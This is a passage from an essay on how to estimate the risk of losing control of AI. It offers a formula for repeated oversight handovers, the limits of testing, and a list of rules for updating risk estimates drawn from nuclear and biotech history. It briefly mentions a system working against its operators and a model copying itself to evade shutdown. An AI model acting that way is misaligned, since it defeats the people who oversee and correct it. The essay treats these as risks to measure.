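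They also point out that a single probability isn't enough, because the risk may recur. If $p$ is the chance of losing control each time people hand oversight to a new chain of systems, and this happens at intervals of $\tau$, the chance of still being in control after a time $t$ is

$$P(t)=(1-p)^{t/\tau}$$

With one handover a year and $p$ at 10%, that chance falls to half in under seven years. With $p$ at 1%, it takes 69 years. Better safeguards would lower $p$ and more caution would lengthen $\tau$, so neither is fixed.

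Tegmark estimates the danger at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He thinks companies cannot just say that they feel good about their systems. He is right, but a calculation today would mostly turn those feelings into numbers. Someone who starts at 90% and someone who starts at 0.1% could each fill in the formula and get their original estimate back.

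Testing alone cannot supply the missing input either. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below three in a million, a company would need about a million independent trials without a failure. The system would also have to behave in those trials as it would in use, and no one can test a system that doesn't exist. Other approaches are at an early stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a proposed structure for arguing that safeguards would hold even if a powerful system worked against its operators. As of October 2026, nobody had demonstrated a safety case of that kind.

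A narrower calculation may be possible for systems that already exist. Bethe only had to show that the bomb he had was far too weak to ignite the air, not that every possible bomb was. A developer might similarly show that a particular system lacks, by a wide margin, some ability that every route to catastrophe requires. That argument has to be made again for each new system, and the margin shrinks as AI improves. It also fails if testers underestimate what the system can do.

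### Rules for stating and updating an estimate

For now, people will go on estimating the risk from AI without being able to calculate it, but the earlier cases suggest how they could make better estimates.

- State the event, the deadline and any condition, such as the war that every forecast of nuclear winter assumes.
- Keep the estimate apart from the limit you would accept, or people will confuse them, as they did with Compton's three in a million.
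- Write down which findings would change the number, and by how much, and check that the possible results average out to the present figure. The skeptics in the 2023 project on AI risk did this for evidence that a model could copy itself and evade shutdown.
- Name the weakest input and try to measure it, as physicists at Oak Ridge did for the fusion of nitrogen.
- Leave room for mechanisms that nobody can yet model, like the surface reactions missing from the ozone forecasts.
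- Count safe experience only for systems like the ones that produced it. Weakened K12 was no test of robust bacteria.
- Don't lower an estimate because people have stopped talking about the danger, as they did for years with nuclear winter.
- When an expert's public position changes, ask what the expert has learned. Berg's draft statement on recombinant DNA grew firmer with almost no new evidence.
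- Publish the reasoning as well as the number, so that someone with no stake in the project can attack it, as Kent did with the Brookhaven report.
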